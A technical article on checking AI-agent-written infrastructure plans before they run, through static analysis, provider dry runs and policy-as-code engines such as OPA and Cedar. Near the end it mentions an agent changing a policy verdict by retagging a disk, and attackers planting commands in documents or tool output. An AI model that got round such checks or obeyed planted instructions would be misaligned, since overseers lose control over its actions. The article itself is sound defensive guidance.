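# Checking AI-generated operational plans before they run: static analysis, provider dry runs and risk classes

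## What an operational plan is and what can be checked before it runs

An operational plan is a structured description of intended changes to a live system, meaning running infrastructure and data. It may be a configuration file, a script, or a list of API calls (requests that one program sends to another through an application programming interface). Engineers have written these plans by hand for years. AI agents, which are language models that can run tools and act on the results, now write them too, and some cloud companies let their agents carry them out.

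Amazon Web Services (AWS), one of these companies, introduced "directed actions" in a 25 August 2026 entry on the *What's new* page for its operations agent, now called AWS Ops Agent. These are operations that a user explicitly asks the agent to perform on the user's accounts. Actions that create or modify anything stay off until the customer enables them. According to AWS, the agent proposes the exact operation, the target and the steps for undoing it, then waits for approval. Microsoft's counterpart, Azure SRE Agent, has an optional autonomous mode in which it makes changes without waiting for approval.

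Whoever approves a plan has to judge it before any of it runs. The alternative is to submit the change and rely on the platform to reject it if something is wrong. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management*, argue that cloud management mostly works this way today and that it serves agents badly. The error arrives late, and the caller has to guess whether the cause was out-of-date information, a hidden dependency, an exhausted quota or someone else's operation in progress. If the platform rejects a step halfway through, the earlier steps remain done. Many mistakes also produce no error, because the platform can accept a valid request to switch off the wrong server.

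### How a plan reaches the live system

The provider is the platform that carries out a change, such as AWS, Microsoft's Azure or a Kubernetes cluster. Customers can use web consoles, command-line tools, code libraries or configuration files, but all of these end in calls to the provider's API. *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* (Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) compares these calls to the system calls of an operating system. There are separate kinds of call for reading, creating, updating and destroying resources. Forms of plan differ in how much happens between the text the agent writes and the calls the provider receives.

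A declarative configuration describes the end state and leaves the steps to a tool. Files that describe infrastructure this way are called infrastructure as code. HashiCorp's Terraform is the most popular tool for working with them, and the company's *What is Terraform?* divides its use into three stages. First, the user or an agent writes a file listing the resources wanted. Terraform then compares the file with the existing infrastructure and lists what it would create, update or destroy. Once the list is approved, Terraform makes the API calls in an order that respects the dependencies between resources.

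HashiCorp uses "plan" for the list that Terraform computes in the middle stage, whereas an operational plan is whatever the agent proposes, in this case the edited file. HashiCorp's *What is Infrastructure as Code with Terraform?* also uses "provider" for the plugin that connects Terraform to a platform, whereas "provider" above means the platform itself.

Terraform uses a state file to record which real object each entry in a configuration file stands for, so that it can compare the two. The state file is the most common example of recorded state, meaning a tool's stored account of what exists. HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State* gives the example of an entry named "foo" that corresponds to a server with the identifier i-abcd1234. The state file also holds the dependencies between objects and a cached copy of their attributes. By default, Terraform refreshes that copy from the provider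 before each run. This is slow on large systems because each query takes hundreds of milliseconds and providers limit how many a customer may send, so some users turn the refresh off. Terraform then relies on the cached copy, even if a colleague has since changed the server through the web console.

Kubernetes is also declarative, but it keeps maintaining the desired state after it has made a change. It runs applications in containers (programs packaged with what they need to run) across a group of machines called a cluster. According to the Kubernetes documentation, almost every object has a spec, which describes its desired state, and a status, which describes its actual state. The cluster's control software continually works to make the status match the spec. An object called a Deployment typically represents an application, and its "replicas" field sets the number of copies. If the spec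 asks for three copies and one fails, Kubernetes starts another. Users usually write the spec in a text file called a manifest, which the command-line tool kubectl converts and sends to the cluster's API.

An agent's plan can also go from generation to execution with very few steps in between. *Agentic Orchestration of HPC Applications in Cloud* (2026) describes a system in which a language model chooses the container, command, size and resources for a scientific computing job. The surrounding program writes the resulting manifest to a temporary directory, applies it with kubectl and monitors whether the job completes or fails.

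The second form of plan, a list of API calls, names each operation, its target and its parameters, so the provider receives roughly what the agent wrote. In *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, the engineer Takayama (2026) tested such a call with AWS's agent. The agent proposed a CreateRoute call to fix a broken connection in a demonstration network. After Takayama pressed Approve, the missing route appeared in the console. AWS gives the agent temporary credentials for each approved action, limited to that operation and the resources concerned. An earlier attempt to restore a deleted firewall rule failed because AWS's list of supported actions did not include the necessary call.

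Declarative files are less direct because a short edit can expand into several calls. Yang and colleagues note that some edits require the tool to destroy and recreate a resource.

The remaining form of plan is a script or runbook. A shell script is a sequence of commands, each of which makes its API calls when it runs. Azure SRE Agent works largely through such commands. It can use any command in the Azure command-line tool that its permissions cover, except for some blocked groups such as deletions. Commands that only read data run immediately, while commands that write need approval unless the agent is in autonomous mode. A runbook documents the procedure for an operational task, and is often written by a person for human colleagues. Users can upload one to Azure SRE Agent, which makes its own execution plan from it.

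Scripts are the hardest form to judge in advance, because a later command can depend on the output of an earlier one, so the full list of calls may not exist until the script has run. *Specifications for Humans, Agents, and Tooling* (2026) gives an example in which a script asks a language model to read a payment request, calculate half of the bill and transfer that amount, which is unknown until the model answers. The paper proposes testing the script against the conditions that the payment API requires, before running it if possible, since a script that aborts midway may already have done something destructive. Commands typed directly into a live system also leave no audit trail and bypass the processes by which teams review changes, according to the Kubernetes documentation.

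### An example: cutting a cloud bill

Suppose that a company asks an agent to reduce its cloud costs. The agent looks around and proposes three steps:

1. Reduce a Kubernetes service from six copies to two, by editing the number in its manifest.
2. Delete an unattached 500 GB disk, with one API call.
3. Change one line of a database's configuration in a Terraform file. The line holds a setting that the provider cannot alter in place.

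It looks like routine cleanup. A reviewer with only these three lines would see fewer copies of something, an unused disk that costs money, and a very small edit. The lines don't show the service's peak traffic, what is on the disk, or how the provider handles the setting's new value. Some of that information is in other files, some is only in the live system, and some may be known only to the person who asked.

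### Five questions about a plan

One can ask five different things about this plan, or any other:

1. Is it well formed? The file has to parse, and its fields and values have to be ones that the tool or API defines.
2. Is it allowed? Organisations have rules of their own, for instance that every disk must use encryption.
3. Would the provider accept it? The caller may lack a permission, or the account may have reached a quota.
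4. What would it change? The answer is a list of the things that the plan would create, alter, replace or delete.
5. Is it what was wanted? The changes have to serve the purpose of the person who made the request, including the parts that the person never spelled out.

A good answer to one of these questions is only weak evidence of a good answer to the others. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, had language models write configuration files for 153 AWS tasks and put each file through a format check, a check against AWS's schema and a real deployment. Of the files with correct syntax, 42.7% failed when deployed. The 2025 figure doesn't show how well agents perform now, but it shows that correct syntax doesn't ensure that a file will deploy. The study scored security and agreement with the user's intent separately, and the files did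 worse on both than on deployment.

Whether a plan is what was wanted is the odd one out, because the standard of comparison may not exist in writing. Grynets, Fursov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Driven DevOps for Multi-Service Environments*, gave a model the source code of three applications, withheld the developers' own deployment files, and asked it to write replacements. All three applications ran, one of them after a version update. Yet the model consistently left out the barriers between networks, the restrictions on which ports the outside world could reach, and the arrangements for serving the front end in production. The application code did not reliably reveal that anyone wanted them. Grynets and colleagues express the gap as a subtraction:

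$$S_{min} = S_{required} - S_{reliably\ inferred}$$

Here $S_{required}$ is everything the deployment has to satisfy, $S_{reliably\ inferred}$ is the part a model can work out from the code, and $S_{min}$ is the remainder, which somebody has to state explicitly. The sample is small, at three applications, but the subtraction applies equally well to a request to cut costs, where the company presumably also wants its service to stay up and its data to survive but did not think to say so.

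### What each check has to work with

The checks that bear on these questions differ mainly in their inputs, and a little notation keeps them apart. Let $a$ be the plan. Static analysis means checking a plan by reading it, without running it or asking the provider, so its result is a function of the plan alone:

$$C(a)$$

Static analysis of a plan gives the same result on a laptop with no network connection as in the company's deployment system, today or next month, as long as the tool and settings are the same.

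A policy check tests the plan against written rules about what is allowed, using facts $F$ that somebody supplies along with it:

$$C(a, F)$$

The facts might include which systems are in production, who owns them, or a copy of the recorded state. The rules belong to $C$. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) defines a gate with more separate inputs. It takes an action, an evidence trace, a policy and a set of invariants (conditions that must stay true) and returns "allow" or "deny". In the shorter notation, the evidence belongs to $F$, and the policy and invariants belong to $C$. In both versions, wrong facts can make the result wrong, and the check cannot detect those errors on its own.

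A provider dry run is a request that the provider processes as far as it can without making the change. Its result depends on two further things, the live state $s_t$ at the time $t$ of the request and the identity $u$ of the caller:

$$D(a, s_t, u)$$

The caller's identity matters because a provider may accept a call from an administrator and refuse the same call from an agent with narrower permissions. A dry run is either a request dry run, which checks whether the provider would accept a single API call, or a change preview, which predicts what a whole plan would create, alter, replace or delete. A preview based on recorded state that hasn't been refreshed uses an old substitute for $s_t$.

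The term "dry run" comes from American firefighting contests, where it meant a race to lay and connect the hose without pumping water. Wordorigins' entry *dry run* (2023) cites its use in a New York newspaper from 1887, and World Wide Words' *Dry run* gives "wet run" as its opposite. By 1941 it was US Army slang for a rehearsal.

Execution comes later, at time $t' > t$, and acts on $s_{t'}$. The dry run's result still applies only if nothing relevant has changed in between. Li and colleagues describe two agents acting on the same virtual machine, a server that exists as software on the provider's hardware. Agent A is trying to delete the machine permanently, while agent B is trying to delete it and build a new one. If B's deletion goes through first, A's deletion fails because the machine is already gone. B then builds the replacement, and A deletes it on a retry.

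The interval does not have to be long. Li and colleagues also ran six operations on Azure, two of which added separate subnets to the same virtual network. Neither addition depended on the other, but when both were sent at the same time, Azure rejected one because an operation on the shared network was still in progress. Their system, CloudWeaver, rechecks each operation against its current record of the cloud and locks the affected resources just before it forwards the call. With CloudWeaver, all six operations succeeded in 25.55 seconds, compared with 33.03 seconds when they were run one at a time.

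## Static analysis: errors that can be found by reading the plan

Static analysis can determine whether a plan is well formed and, with enough rules, can find some of the reasons a provider would reject it. Chiari, De Pascalis and Pradella (2022), in *Static Analysis of Infrastructure as Code*, contrast it with dynamic approaches such as testing and monitoring, which need a real deployment. The main advantage of static analysis is its lower cost, since testing a faulty plan means building and paying for an isolated copy of the infrastructure.

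In the notation $C(a)$, the plan $a$ is the only input that varies, but $C$ can contain the grammar of a language, every property that a provider defines, and hundreds of rules about how resources fit together. Static analysis can therefore use facts about the provider that are the same for every customer and change slowly enough to ship with a tool, but it cannot use facts about one customer's account.

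### Syntax

The lowest level is grammar. This fragment of a Kubernetes manifest has a fault that is easy to make when adding a line to an existing file:

```yaml
spec:
  replicas: 2
  replicas: 6
```

Manifests are usually written in a text format called YAML. Many YAML parsers accept a repeated key like this one and keep the last value, in which case the service would stay at six copies and nobody would see an error. The checker yamllint reports repeated keys, syntax errors and untidy indentation. Terraform's own parser checks Terraform files for such errors, typically a missing quotation mark or bracket.

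Language models rarely make syntax errors. In *IaC Generation with LLMs*, Nekrasov, Fossati and colleagues (2025) gave 458 Terraform tasks to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Of the 774 errors that Terraform reported, they classified only 12 as syntax errors. Grynets and colleagues cite a later benchmark of three infrastructure languages in which syntax was also no longer the main obstacle for leading models.

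### Schema

A schema lists the types of resource that a provider offers, the properties of each type, the kind of value each property takes and which properties are compulsory. Schema errors made up 94.5% of the total in the GPT-4o study. The following database definition has three:

```hcl
resource "aws_db_instance" "orders" {
  disk_size_gb = 200
  multi_az     = "sometimes"
}
```

The command `terraform validate` can find an argument that doesn't exist (`disk_size_gb` instead of `allocated_storage`), a value of the wrong type (`multi_az` must be true or false) and a missing required argument (`instance_class`). It does this by comparing the file with the schema in the provider plugin installed on the user's machine. According to HashiCorp's *terraform validate command*, it doesn't contact the provider's API or any remotely stored state, and its result doesn't depend on the values of input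 variables or on existing infrastructure. It can also print the file, line and explanation for each error as structured data, which makes it easy for an agent to correct its own work.

For CloudFormation, AWS's own infrastructure-as-code service, the equivalent is a tool called cfn-lint. It goes further into values. An example in its documentation contains this line:

```yaml
InstanceType: nt.x4superlarge
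```

The value is text, as it should be, but AWS sells no server of that size. The tool can also check a file against what particular AWS regions offer, because it includes a copy of that information. AWS describes the checking of values as a "best effort". CloudFormation lets users build a value from nested functions, and if cfn-lint can't work out the result, it raises no error, so a clean report may include values that were never checked.

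The stored schemas also go out of date and reject properties that the provider has added since, so cfn-lint has an option to download new ones. Models have a similar problem. In *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro and two smaller models failed validation mainly because they wrote code for a different version of the provider's plugin.

### References and cycles

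Resources refer to one another, and each reference needs a target. An AWS support page shows a server definition with this line, in a file that contains nothing called "test":

```yaml
ImageId: !Ref test
```

CloudFormation rejects the file with the message "Unresolved resource dependencies [test]". A subtler fault arises when every reference has a target but the references form a loop:

```hcl
resource "aws_kms_key" "logs" {
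  policy = "... ${aws_cloudwatch_log_group.app.arn} ..."
}

resource "aws_cloudwatch_log_group" "app" {
  kms_key_id = aws_kms_key.logs.arn
}
```

Suppose an encryption key has a policy that names the log group allowed to use it, and the log group names the key. Terraform has to create one of them first, but each needs an identifier that the other receives only on creation. To find such loops, a checker can represent every resource as a point and every reference as an arrow, then repeatedly remove any resource that doesn't depend on another remaining resource. If it can't remove them all, those left contain a cycle. This test is fast and finds every cycle without false alarms.

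GPT-5.4 made both of these errors in *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform*. In scenarios that combined private networks with encryption, it and Claude Opus 4 failed mostly by referring to resources they had never declared. The evaluation attributes these failures to the models attempting more elaborate and more secure designs, then leaving out pieces the designs needed. Weaker models such as CodeLlama 13B failed earlier, on basic structure. *Multi-Agent Code-Orchestrated Generation for Reliable Infrastructure-as-Code* (2025) attributes loops to models treating code as flat text, since a loop is a property of the whole graph and not of any single line. All of these models are older than the best ones available now.

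### Rules that span several resources

A file can pass all of these checks and still describe something that the cloud will refuse to build. Here a virtual machine in one Azure region uses a network card in another (the snippet omits the other compulsory arguments):

```hcl
resource "azurerm_network_interface" "card" {
  location = "eastus"
}

resource "azurerm_linux_virtual_machine" "web" {
  location              = "westus"
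  network_interface_ids = [azurerm_network_interface.card.id]
}
```

A plan can put a virtual machine and its network card in different regions. Both regions exist and the reference between the two resources has a target, but Azure requires them to be in the same region. *Unearthing Semantic Checks for Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Programs* (Qiu, Kon and colleagues, 2024) calls the difference between what the configuration language accepts and what the cloud requires the "semantic gap". Closing it by hand is hard because Terraform's core is the same for every provider, providers' plugins allow only simple rules about individual attributes, and many of the clouds' requirements are poorly documented. Qiu and colleagues therefore built Zodiac, a tool that infers the rules from configuration files other people have published.

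They collected 26,000 repositories from the code-sharing site GitHub, which yielded about 6,000 usable projects, and concentrated on 52 common types of Azure resource. Zodiac treats each project as a graph and looks for patterns that fit one of 84 templates. One template is "if a resource of type A connects to one of type B, then a certain attribute of A equals a certain attribute of B". Each match becomes a candidate rule of the form "if $X$, then $Y$", and Zodiac scores the candidates on two statistics:

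$$\text{confidence} = P(Y \mid X) \qquad\qquad \text{lift} = \frac{P(Y \mid X)}{P(Y)}$$

Confidence is low if many projects break the rule. A lift close to 1 suggests that a rule holds only by coincidence. For example, if nearly every disk in the collection is encrypted, the rule "large disks have encryption" will have high confidence, but its lift will be close to 1 because size makes no difference. The two filters discarded about 5,600 of about 9,800 candidates. Zodiac also used GPT-4 to fill in numbers that couldn't be learned from so few projects, such as how many network cards each of more than 100 sizes of virtual machine can take.

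People may follow a rule out of habit even if Azure doesn't enforce it, so Zodiac tests each remaining candidate rule by deploying two nearly identical programs, one that obeys the rule and one that breaks it. If the first deploys and the second fails, the rule passes.

The hard part is breaking only one rule at a time. For example, a virtual network may contain only one gateway. Adding a second gateway in the same subnet (a subdivision of the network) would break that rule, but it would also break the rule that a subnet may contain only one gateway, so the failure could be due to either rule. Zodiac avoids this by using a solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of logical conditions. The solver puts the new gateway in a new subnet whose address range doesn't overlap with the existing subnet's, because an overlap would break yet another rule. If two rules always break together,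 Zodiac accepts them as a group and counts them once.

After three days of testing, 539 rules had passed. Qiu and colleagues then found that 29 of these were wrong, which left 510. They found 17 through an automatic search for projects that broke a rule and still deployed, and 12 by checking the documentation and writing their own tests. One of the 29 required a virtual machine on a network to name the image that its disk is copied from. Azure allows people to attach an existing disk instead, but too few projects in the collection did this to reveal the exception. Rules that Zodiac missed are harder to count, because it can only propose rules that its templates can express and its sources contain.

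The rule about regions has this form, where "conn" means that the first resource refers to the second:

$$\text{conn}(vm, nic) \Rightarrow vm.location = nic.location$$

In the snippet above, the machine refers to the card, so the condition on the left holds. The right side fails because "westus" does not match "eastus", and a checker can report the error without contacting Azure.

Another of the 510 rules reserves a gateway's subnet for gateways:

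$$\text{conn}(gateway, subnet) \Rightarrow \text{number of other resources in } subnet = 0$$

An example in the official documentation for Terraform's Azure plugin broke the equivalent rule for application gateways, which distribute web traffic. It declared two subnets but put both the gateway and a network card in the first, so the card had to be moved to the second. The example also gave the gateway a "Basic"-grade public address, whereas Azure requires "Standard". Changing only the grade would have caused a new failure, because the example specified dynamic allocation, which Standard addresses can't use. Someone relying on deployment errors might have found these problems one at a time. The plugin's developers corrected this example and three others after Qiu and colleagues reported them.

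Qiu and colleagues tested how much of this existing tools already covered by running about 500 programs that broke Zodiac's rules through `terraform validate`. It flagged 11.74% of them, mostly for generic syntax problems, and identified a real violation in about 4%. Security scanners also flagged some, but for unsafe settings, which are a matter for policy checks. The result shows that `terraform validate` lacked most of Zodiac's rules. It doesn't measure what share of all deployment failures the command would miss, because the test programs were built from those rules. Of the projects that Zodiac had used for testing, 85 (2.0%) contained violations.

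Such faults take more work to fix when they are found late. Azure will build two private networks with overlapping address ranges and fail only when it creates the tunnel between them. Most changes to a network's range can't be made directly, so the owner has to rebuild the networks and everything in them. In Zodiac's tests, 2.43% of failures produced no error during deployment, typically because one resource had overwritten another.

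AWS has since moved some early checking into its own platform. In November 2025, AWS (2025) announced that CloudFormation would check for common errors when a user creates a change set, which is a preview of changes. AWS's *Validate stack deployments* now lists six checks, two of which also run on direct creations and updates. One of the six compares properties with AWS's schemas, and would stop an operation if, for example, a storage bucket's notification settings lacked a required field. The other five belong with provider dry runs because they depend on the account, such as whether a name is already in use, whether a quota has room or whether a bucket due for deletion is empty. AWS's *CloudFormationValidatePlugin Class* describes how to run CloudFormation's validation engine, with its built-in rules, from programs that generate templates.

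These checks are useful but don't replace Zodiac. AWS's list has no entry for relations between two resources in the same file, and the validation skips many resource types, including DNS records and disk attachments. Zodiac, in turn, ignores differences between regions and the quotas of individual accounts. A static tool could store the regional differences, which are public, as cfn-lint already does for some. Mining would not reveal the quotas, because they vary from customer to customer.

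### Why the form of the plan matters

Everything so far depends on declarative files using a limited language. A Terraform or CloudFormation file describes a finite set of resources. It can contain conditions and repeat a definition for each item in a list, but it can't contain a loop that might run forever. A checker can therefore visit every resource and reference, and if it finds no cycle, there is none. Some values remain unknown, such as an address that the provider will assign on creation.

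Some tools, such as Pulumi and AWS's Cloud Development Kit (CDK), let engineers define infrastructure in ordinary programming languages like Python or TypeScript. Qiu and colleagues expect these programs to need more advanced analysis. Running a CDK program produces a CloudFormation template without deploying anything, and they suggest checking that template instead of the program.

Changing the language does little about the most common type of defect, though. *A Defect Taxonomy for Infrastructure as Code* (Oliveira, Paiva and colleagues, 2025) studied 541 open-source and company repositories and found that the most frequent category was configuration data, meaning incorrect settings or values. A schema can reject a value of the wrong type, but not a legal value that is wrong for the job.

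A shell script is a general program, and that changes what analysis can achieve. Consider a command for clearing out a folder of old reports:

```bash
rm -rf "$OLD_REPORTS"/*
```

The shell replaces `$OLD_REPORTS` with the variable's value before it runs the command. If the value is `/data/reports/2023`, the command deletes the contents of that folder. If the variable is unset, the shell substitutes an empty string, and the same script runs `rm -rf /*`, which tries to delete every file on the machine.

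ShellCheck, a widely used static checker for shell scripts, can still flag this dangerous pattern. It recommends writing `${OLD_REPORTS:?}`, which makes the shell stop with an error if the variable is empty. But it can't determine which folder the command will delete, because the variable's value may come from the machine's settings or the output of an earlier command. A trial run would identify the folder only for the conditions of that run.

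Static analysis of scripts also has a theoretical limit. If a script runs another program and then deletes a disk, whether it deletes the disk depends on whether the other program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this correctly for every program, and Henry Rice extended the result in 1953 to every non-trivial question about what programs compute. An analyser for scripts must therefore raise some false alarms, miss some faults or sometimes give no answer. Many scripts are simple enough to analyse completely, but there is no guarantee that a given script will be one of them.

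The two forms can also appear in the same file. Chiari and colleagues point out that server configuration tools, such as Ansible, often allow shell scripts inside their files. A schema check treats such a script as text and passes it if the field accepts text.

### Invented identifiers

Language models sometimes write names that look right but don't exist. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (2026) counts invented libraries, functions and parameters as hallucinations. It excludes syntax errors, which break the rules of the language but don't misstate any facts. Infrastructure plans have similar errors, which make a good test of static analysis.

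Of the 774 errors in GPT-4o's Terraform files, 326 were arguments that were not allowed where the model had put them, 104 were unsupported blocks (nested groups of arguments) and 44 were resource types that do not exist. Nekrasov and colleagues searched the changelog of Terraform's AWS plugin to check whether the arguments came from an older version. They found no record of deprecation for 94.8% of the arguments and classed these as invented. The true share is probably a little lower, because this method would also count real names used in the wrong place. Their sample error, for example, is a rejection of `set_identifier` in a DNS record, but DNS records do have an argument with that name. They suspect that the model learned names from public projects, where teams define their own variables.

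Terraform caught all of these errors before deploying anything. The schema is a complete list of valid names, so a name that isn't on it must be wrong. Two versions of an API call to delete a disk on AWS, which calls its disks volumes, show where this stops working:

```text
DeleteVolume(DiskId   = "vol-0f3a9c21d7e45b680")
DeleteVolume(VolumeId = "vol-0f3a9c21d7e45b680")
```

The first fails a schema check because the operation has no parameter called `DiskId`. The second passes because its parameter is real and the identifier has the right form, a prefix followed by 17 hexadecimal digits. But the disk may not exist, and $C(a)$ cannot detect this because the list of existing disks is part of the live state $s_t$, which is not one of its inputs. A model can produce a plausible identifier as easily as a plausible argument.

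AWS leaves this check to its users. When a template contains a hard-coded identifier for an external resource, AWS advises them to verify that the identifier is correct and that the resource exists and is in the right region. The same fault occurs in ordinary software. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) has a category for code that relies on missing files or other missing external resources.

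An agent can avoid part of the problem by using references. If the same Terraform configuration declares the disk, the plan can refer to it by its declared name instead of copying its identifier. `terraform validate` then reports a misspelt name as an undeclared reference, but passing this check doesn't prove that the disk exists.

### What static analysis finds in the cost-cutting plan

In the first step, the agent changes the number of copies from six to two. Static analysis confirms that the manifest parses, that `replicas` is a real field and that 2 is a valid value. If the files also define an autoscaler for the service with a minimum of four copies, a rule that checks both resources could detect the conflict, since the autoscaler would raise the number again. The files contain nothing about peak traffic, so static analysis cannot determine whether two copies are enough to handle it.

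The second step is a single call. The operation exists, the required parameter is present and the identifier is well formed, so static analysis would pass the call even if the disk held the company's only backup or did not exist.

The third step is the one-line edit to the database. The argument exists and the new value has the right type, so `terraform validate` reports that the configuration is valid. The provider can't change this setting in place, but the command doesn't detect the change because it ignores existing state and has no old value to compare with the new one.

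## Policy checks: whether a valid plan is allowed

The call that deletes the disk in the cost-cutting plan is valid, so AWS will delete the disk if it exists and the agent has permission. But the company may still forbid the deletion. For example, it may not allow anyone to delete anything in production (the systems that customers use) without an approved change request, a written proposal signed off by a responsible colleague. AWS doesn't have the company's rules, so the company has to check the plan against them itself.

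Many companies use policy as code to check whether a valid plan is allowed. *An Empirical Study of Policy-as-Code Adoption in Open-Source Software Projects* (2026) defines it as writing policies as executable rules that a dedicated engine evaluates. The rules are separate from the programs that propose changes, so the same rule applies to a plan from an agent, an engineer or a nightly script.

### From a written rule to a verdict

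A program first turns the proposed action into structured facts, meaning named fields with values. For the disk they might be:

```text
action           delete
resource_type    disk
resource_id      vol-0f3a9c21d7e45b680
environment      production
requester        cost-agent
change_request   none
```

The plan supplies only the action, the resource type and the identifier. The environment comes from a tag, a label somebody attached to the disk. The requester comes from the login session, and the change request's status comes from the company's ticketing system. These outside facts are the $F$ in $C(a, F)$.

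The engine then evaluates the rule, which looks like this in pseudocode:

```text
rule "production deletions need approval":
    DENY if action = "delete"
        and environment = "production"
        and change_request is not "approved"

if no rule denies the action: ALLOW
```

All three conditions hold, so the engine returns a refusal and the reason for it:

```text
DENY
rule:    production deletions need approval
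reason:  the disk is in production and has no approved change request
```

An agent can use the reason to ask for approval or to drop the step. The evaluation is deterministic, so the same facts and rules always produce the same verdict. If a colleague approves the change request, the last condition fails and the engine allows the deletion, even if the colleague didn't notice that the disk holds the company's only backup.

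### Engines and scanners

Open Policy Agent (OPA) is an open-source engine for almost any kind of rule. It takes any structured data, evaluates it against rules written in a language called Rego, and returns a decision. The program that requested the decision has to enforce it, because OPA doesn't block anything itself.

The tutorial Open Policy Agent's *Terraform* applies OPA to the list of changes that Terraform computes. A Terraform command converts the list to JSON, a common text format for structured data, and OPA reads the type of each resource and the action that Terraform intends to take. The sample policy gives the whole plan a score:

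$$\text{score} = \sum_{t} \left( w_t^{\text{delete}} d_t + w_t^{\text{create}} c_t + w_t^{\text{modify}} m_t \right)$$

Here $d_t$, $c_t$ and $m_t$ count the deletions, creations and modifications of resources of type $t$, and each $w$ is a weight. Deleting an auto-scaling group, which is a set of servers that grows and shrinks with demand, adds 100 points, while creating one adds 10. Deleting a single server adds 10 points, and creating one adds 1. OPA approves a plan if it scores below 30 and doesn't change access permissions. A plan that creates one group and one server scores 11 and passes. The tutorial's larger plan creates three groups and a server, scores 31 and fails.

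Terraform's list also contains information that the edited file lacks. The database step in the cost-cutting plan is a one-line edit, but if Terraform has to replace the database, its list includes a deletion, and the rule about production can apply to that deletion. However, the list lacks values that the provider has yet to assign, so at this stage OPA can't test rules that depend on them.

Cedar, a language that AWS developed, is used only to decide whether a user or program may take a particular action on a particular resource in a given context. Its rules either permit or forbid requests. According to the Cedar documentation, the engine refuses a request if any "forbid" rule matches it. Otherwise, it allows the request if a "permit" rule matches and refuses it if no rule does. AWS has proved that the engine follows this scheme and that the order of the rules doesn't affect the decision.

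A company that hasn't written any rules can start with a ready-made security scanner. Checkov includes more than 750 predefined policies for infrastructure files, some of which implement published industry standards. Trivy's *Misconfiguration Scanning* describes similar built-in checks for Terraform, CloudFormation and Kubernetes files, among others. A typical check looks for this line in a firewall rule:

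```hcl
cidr_blocks = ["0.0.0.0/0"]
```

The line is valid and the provider will accept it, but it admits traffic from any address on the internet. Scanners like these can usually work from the file alone, with $F$ empty or nearly so. They are policy checks because they test whether a setting is acceptable. Their built-in rules cover general good practice, so a company must supply any rule about its own change requests, and both tools accept custom rules.

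### When a tag is missing or wrong

Suppose that nobody tagged the disk. The facts are otherwise the same as before:

```text
action           delete
resource_type    disk
resource_id      vol-0f3a9c21d7e45b680
environment      (missing)
requester        cost-agent
change_request   none

verdict:         ALLOW
```

The condition about production no longer holds, so the rule doesn't apply, and the plan passes because no other rule blocks it. It would also pass if somebody had typed "prod" instead of "production", or had copied a "test" tag from another disk. The disk and its contents have not changed since the engine rejected the plan.

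A policy engine can pass a plan it should deny because a field is missing. In Rego, the language used by Open Policy Agent (OPA), a reference to a missing field is "undefined". OPA's *Policy Language* warns that any comparison with an undefined value is also undefined, even "not equal to", so a deny rule that depends on one produces no output. HCP Terraform, HashiCorp's hosted version of Terraform, can run OPA rules and reports a pass if the query returns an empty list, according to *Define Open Policy Agent policies for HCP Terraform*. If the query asks for denials, a plan with a missing tag can therefore get the same result as a plan with nothing wrong.

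Cedar treats the same situation as an error. If a "forbid" rule reads an attribute that doesn't exist, the engine skips the rule, and a broad "permit" rule may let the deletion through. Its designers considered refusing every request that causes an error, but then one faulty rule added to a hundred good ones could block everything. Instead, they chose to return the errors with the decision, so that the calling program can still refuse the request.

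This is the main objection to policy checks: they cover only what someone wrote down, and they depend on true facts. The usual reply is to deny by default. The company lists the deletions it allows and refuses the rest:

```text
ALLOW if action = "delete"
     and environment is "development" or "test"

ALLOW if action = "delete"
     and environment = "production"
     and change_request = "approved"

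otherwise: DENY
```

Rego has a keyword for this purpose. In the example in Styra's *Rego Keyword*, a policy with a default returns "false" when a field is missing, where it would otherwise return nothing. For a production disk without an approved change request, the two ways of writing the rule compare as follows:

| Environment tag on the disk | Deny listed cases | Allow listed cases |
|---|---|---|
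| production | deny | deny |
| missing | allow | deny |
| prod | allow | deny |
| test | allow | allow |

Denying by default handles missing or unrecognized tags, but it doesn't catch a plausible tag that is wrong. It also blocks the deletion of every untagged disk, including ones nobody needs, so a team in a hurry might tag disks carelessly.

More reliable sources for the facts help more with false tags. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives an example of a discount rule that uses a customer's tier and the size of an order. The tier comes from the login token, which the language model can't alter, while the order size comes from the model's own request. A company that keeps production in a separate cloud account could likewise determine a disk's environment from the account that contains it. It could also take approvals from the ticketing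 system, never from a field the agent fills in. An agent with permission to edit tags could change the policy check's result by retagging the disk, so tag edits need their own rule.

A policy that denies by default can still let a great deal through if its "allow" rule is loose. The policy in OPA's Terraform tutorial would approve a plan to delete every database in the account, because it has weights only for auto-scaling groups and servers, and deleting a database adds nothing to the score. Its ban on changing access permissions never takes effect, because the rule matches only a resource type called exactly `aws_iam`, and Terraform's real types have longer names, such as `aws_iam_role`. The tutorial is a simplified teaching example, but a company that copied the policy would get the same approvals and no warning.

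### Keeping the language model out of the verdict

Oracle published a reference architecture in July 2026 that lets language models help draft policy rules, but not decide whether a plan is allowed. A policy owner first states a requirement in ordinary language. A model may then translate it into a candidate rule, using an approved vocabulary for things like "delete" and "production". A conventional program checks the rule's syntax, types and required fields, and analysis tools look for conflicts with other rules. People review and approve the rule before it goes into use.

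When an agent proposes an action, the system converts it into facts, and a deterministic engine returns ALLOW or DENY with the matching rule and the reason, without involving a model. The system can also record the facts, the verdict, the time and the policy version for later investigation. In Oracle's example, which is close to the cost-cutting plan, an assistant proposes to delete idle servers, and the engine refuses because one of them is in production and has no approved change request.

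Oracle calls the architecture conceptual and reports no measurements, so it doesn't show how many harmful actions such a system would stop or how many harmless ones it would block. The case for it rests on AWS's argument that models don't robustly distinguish instructions from data, so an attacker can plant a command in a document or a tool's output and have the model follow it. A rule engine that receives only a few named fields is much harder to manipulate this way, provided that the attacker can't reach the source of those fields.

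AWS sells a similar system. A gateway between the agent and its tools blocks any call that no Cedar rule permits. It also hides from the agent any tool that the rules would always deny. As in Oracle's design, a model can draft the rules, and other software checks the drafts. AWS reports that this checking makes the drafts significantly more accurate, but gives no figures.

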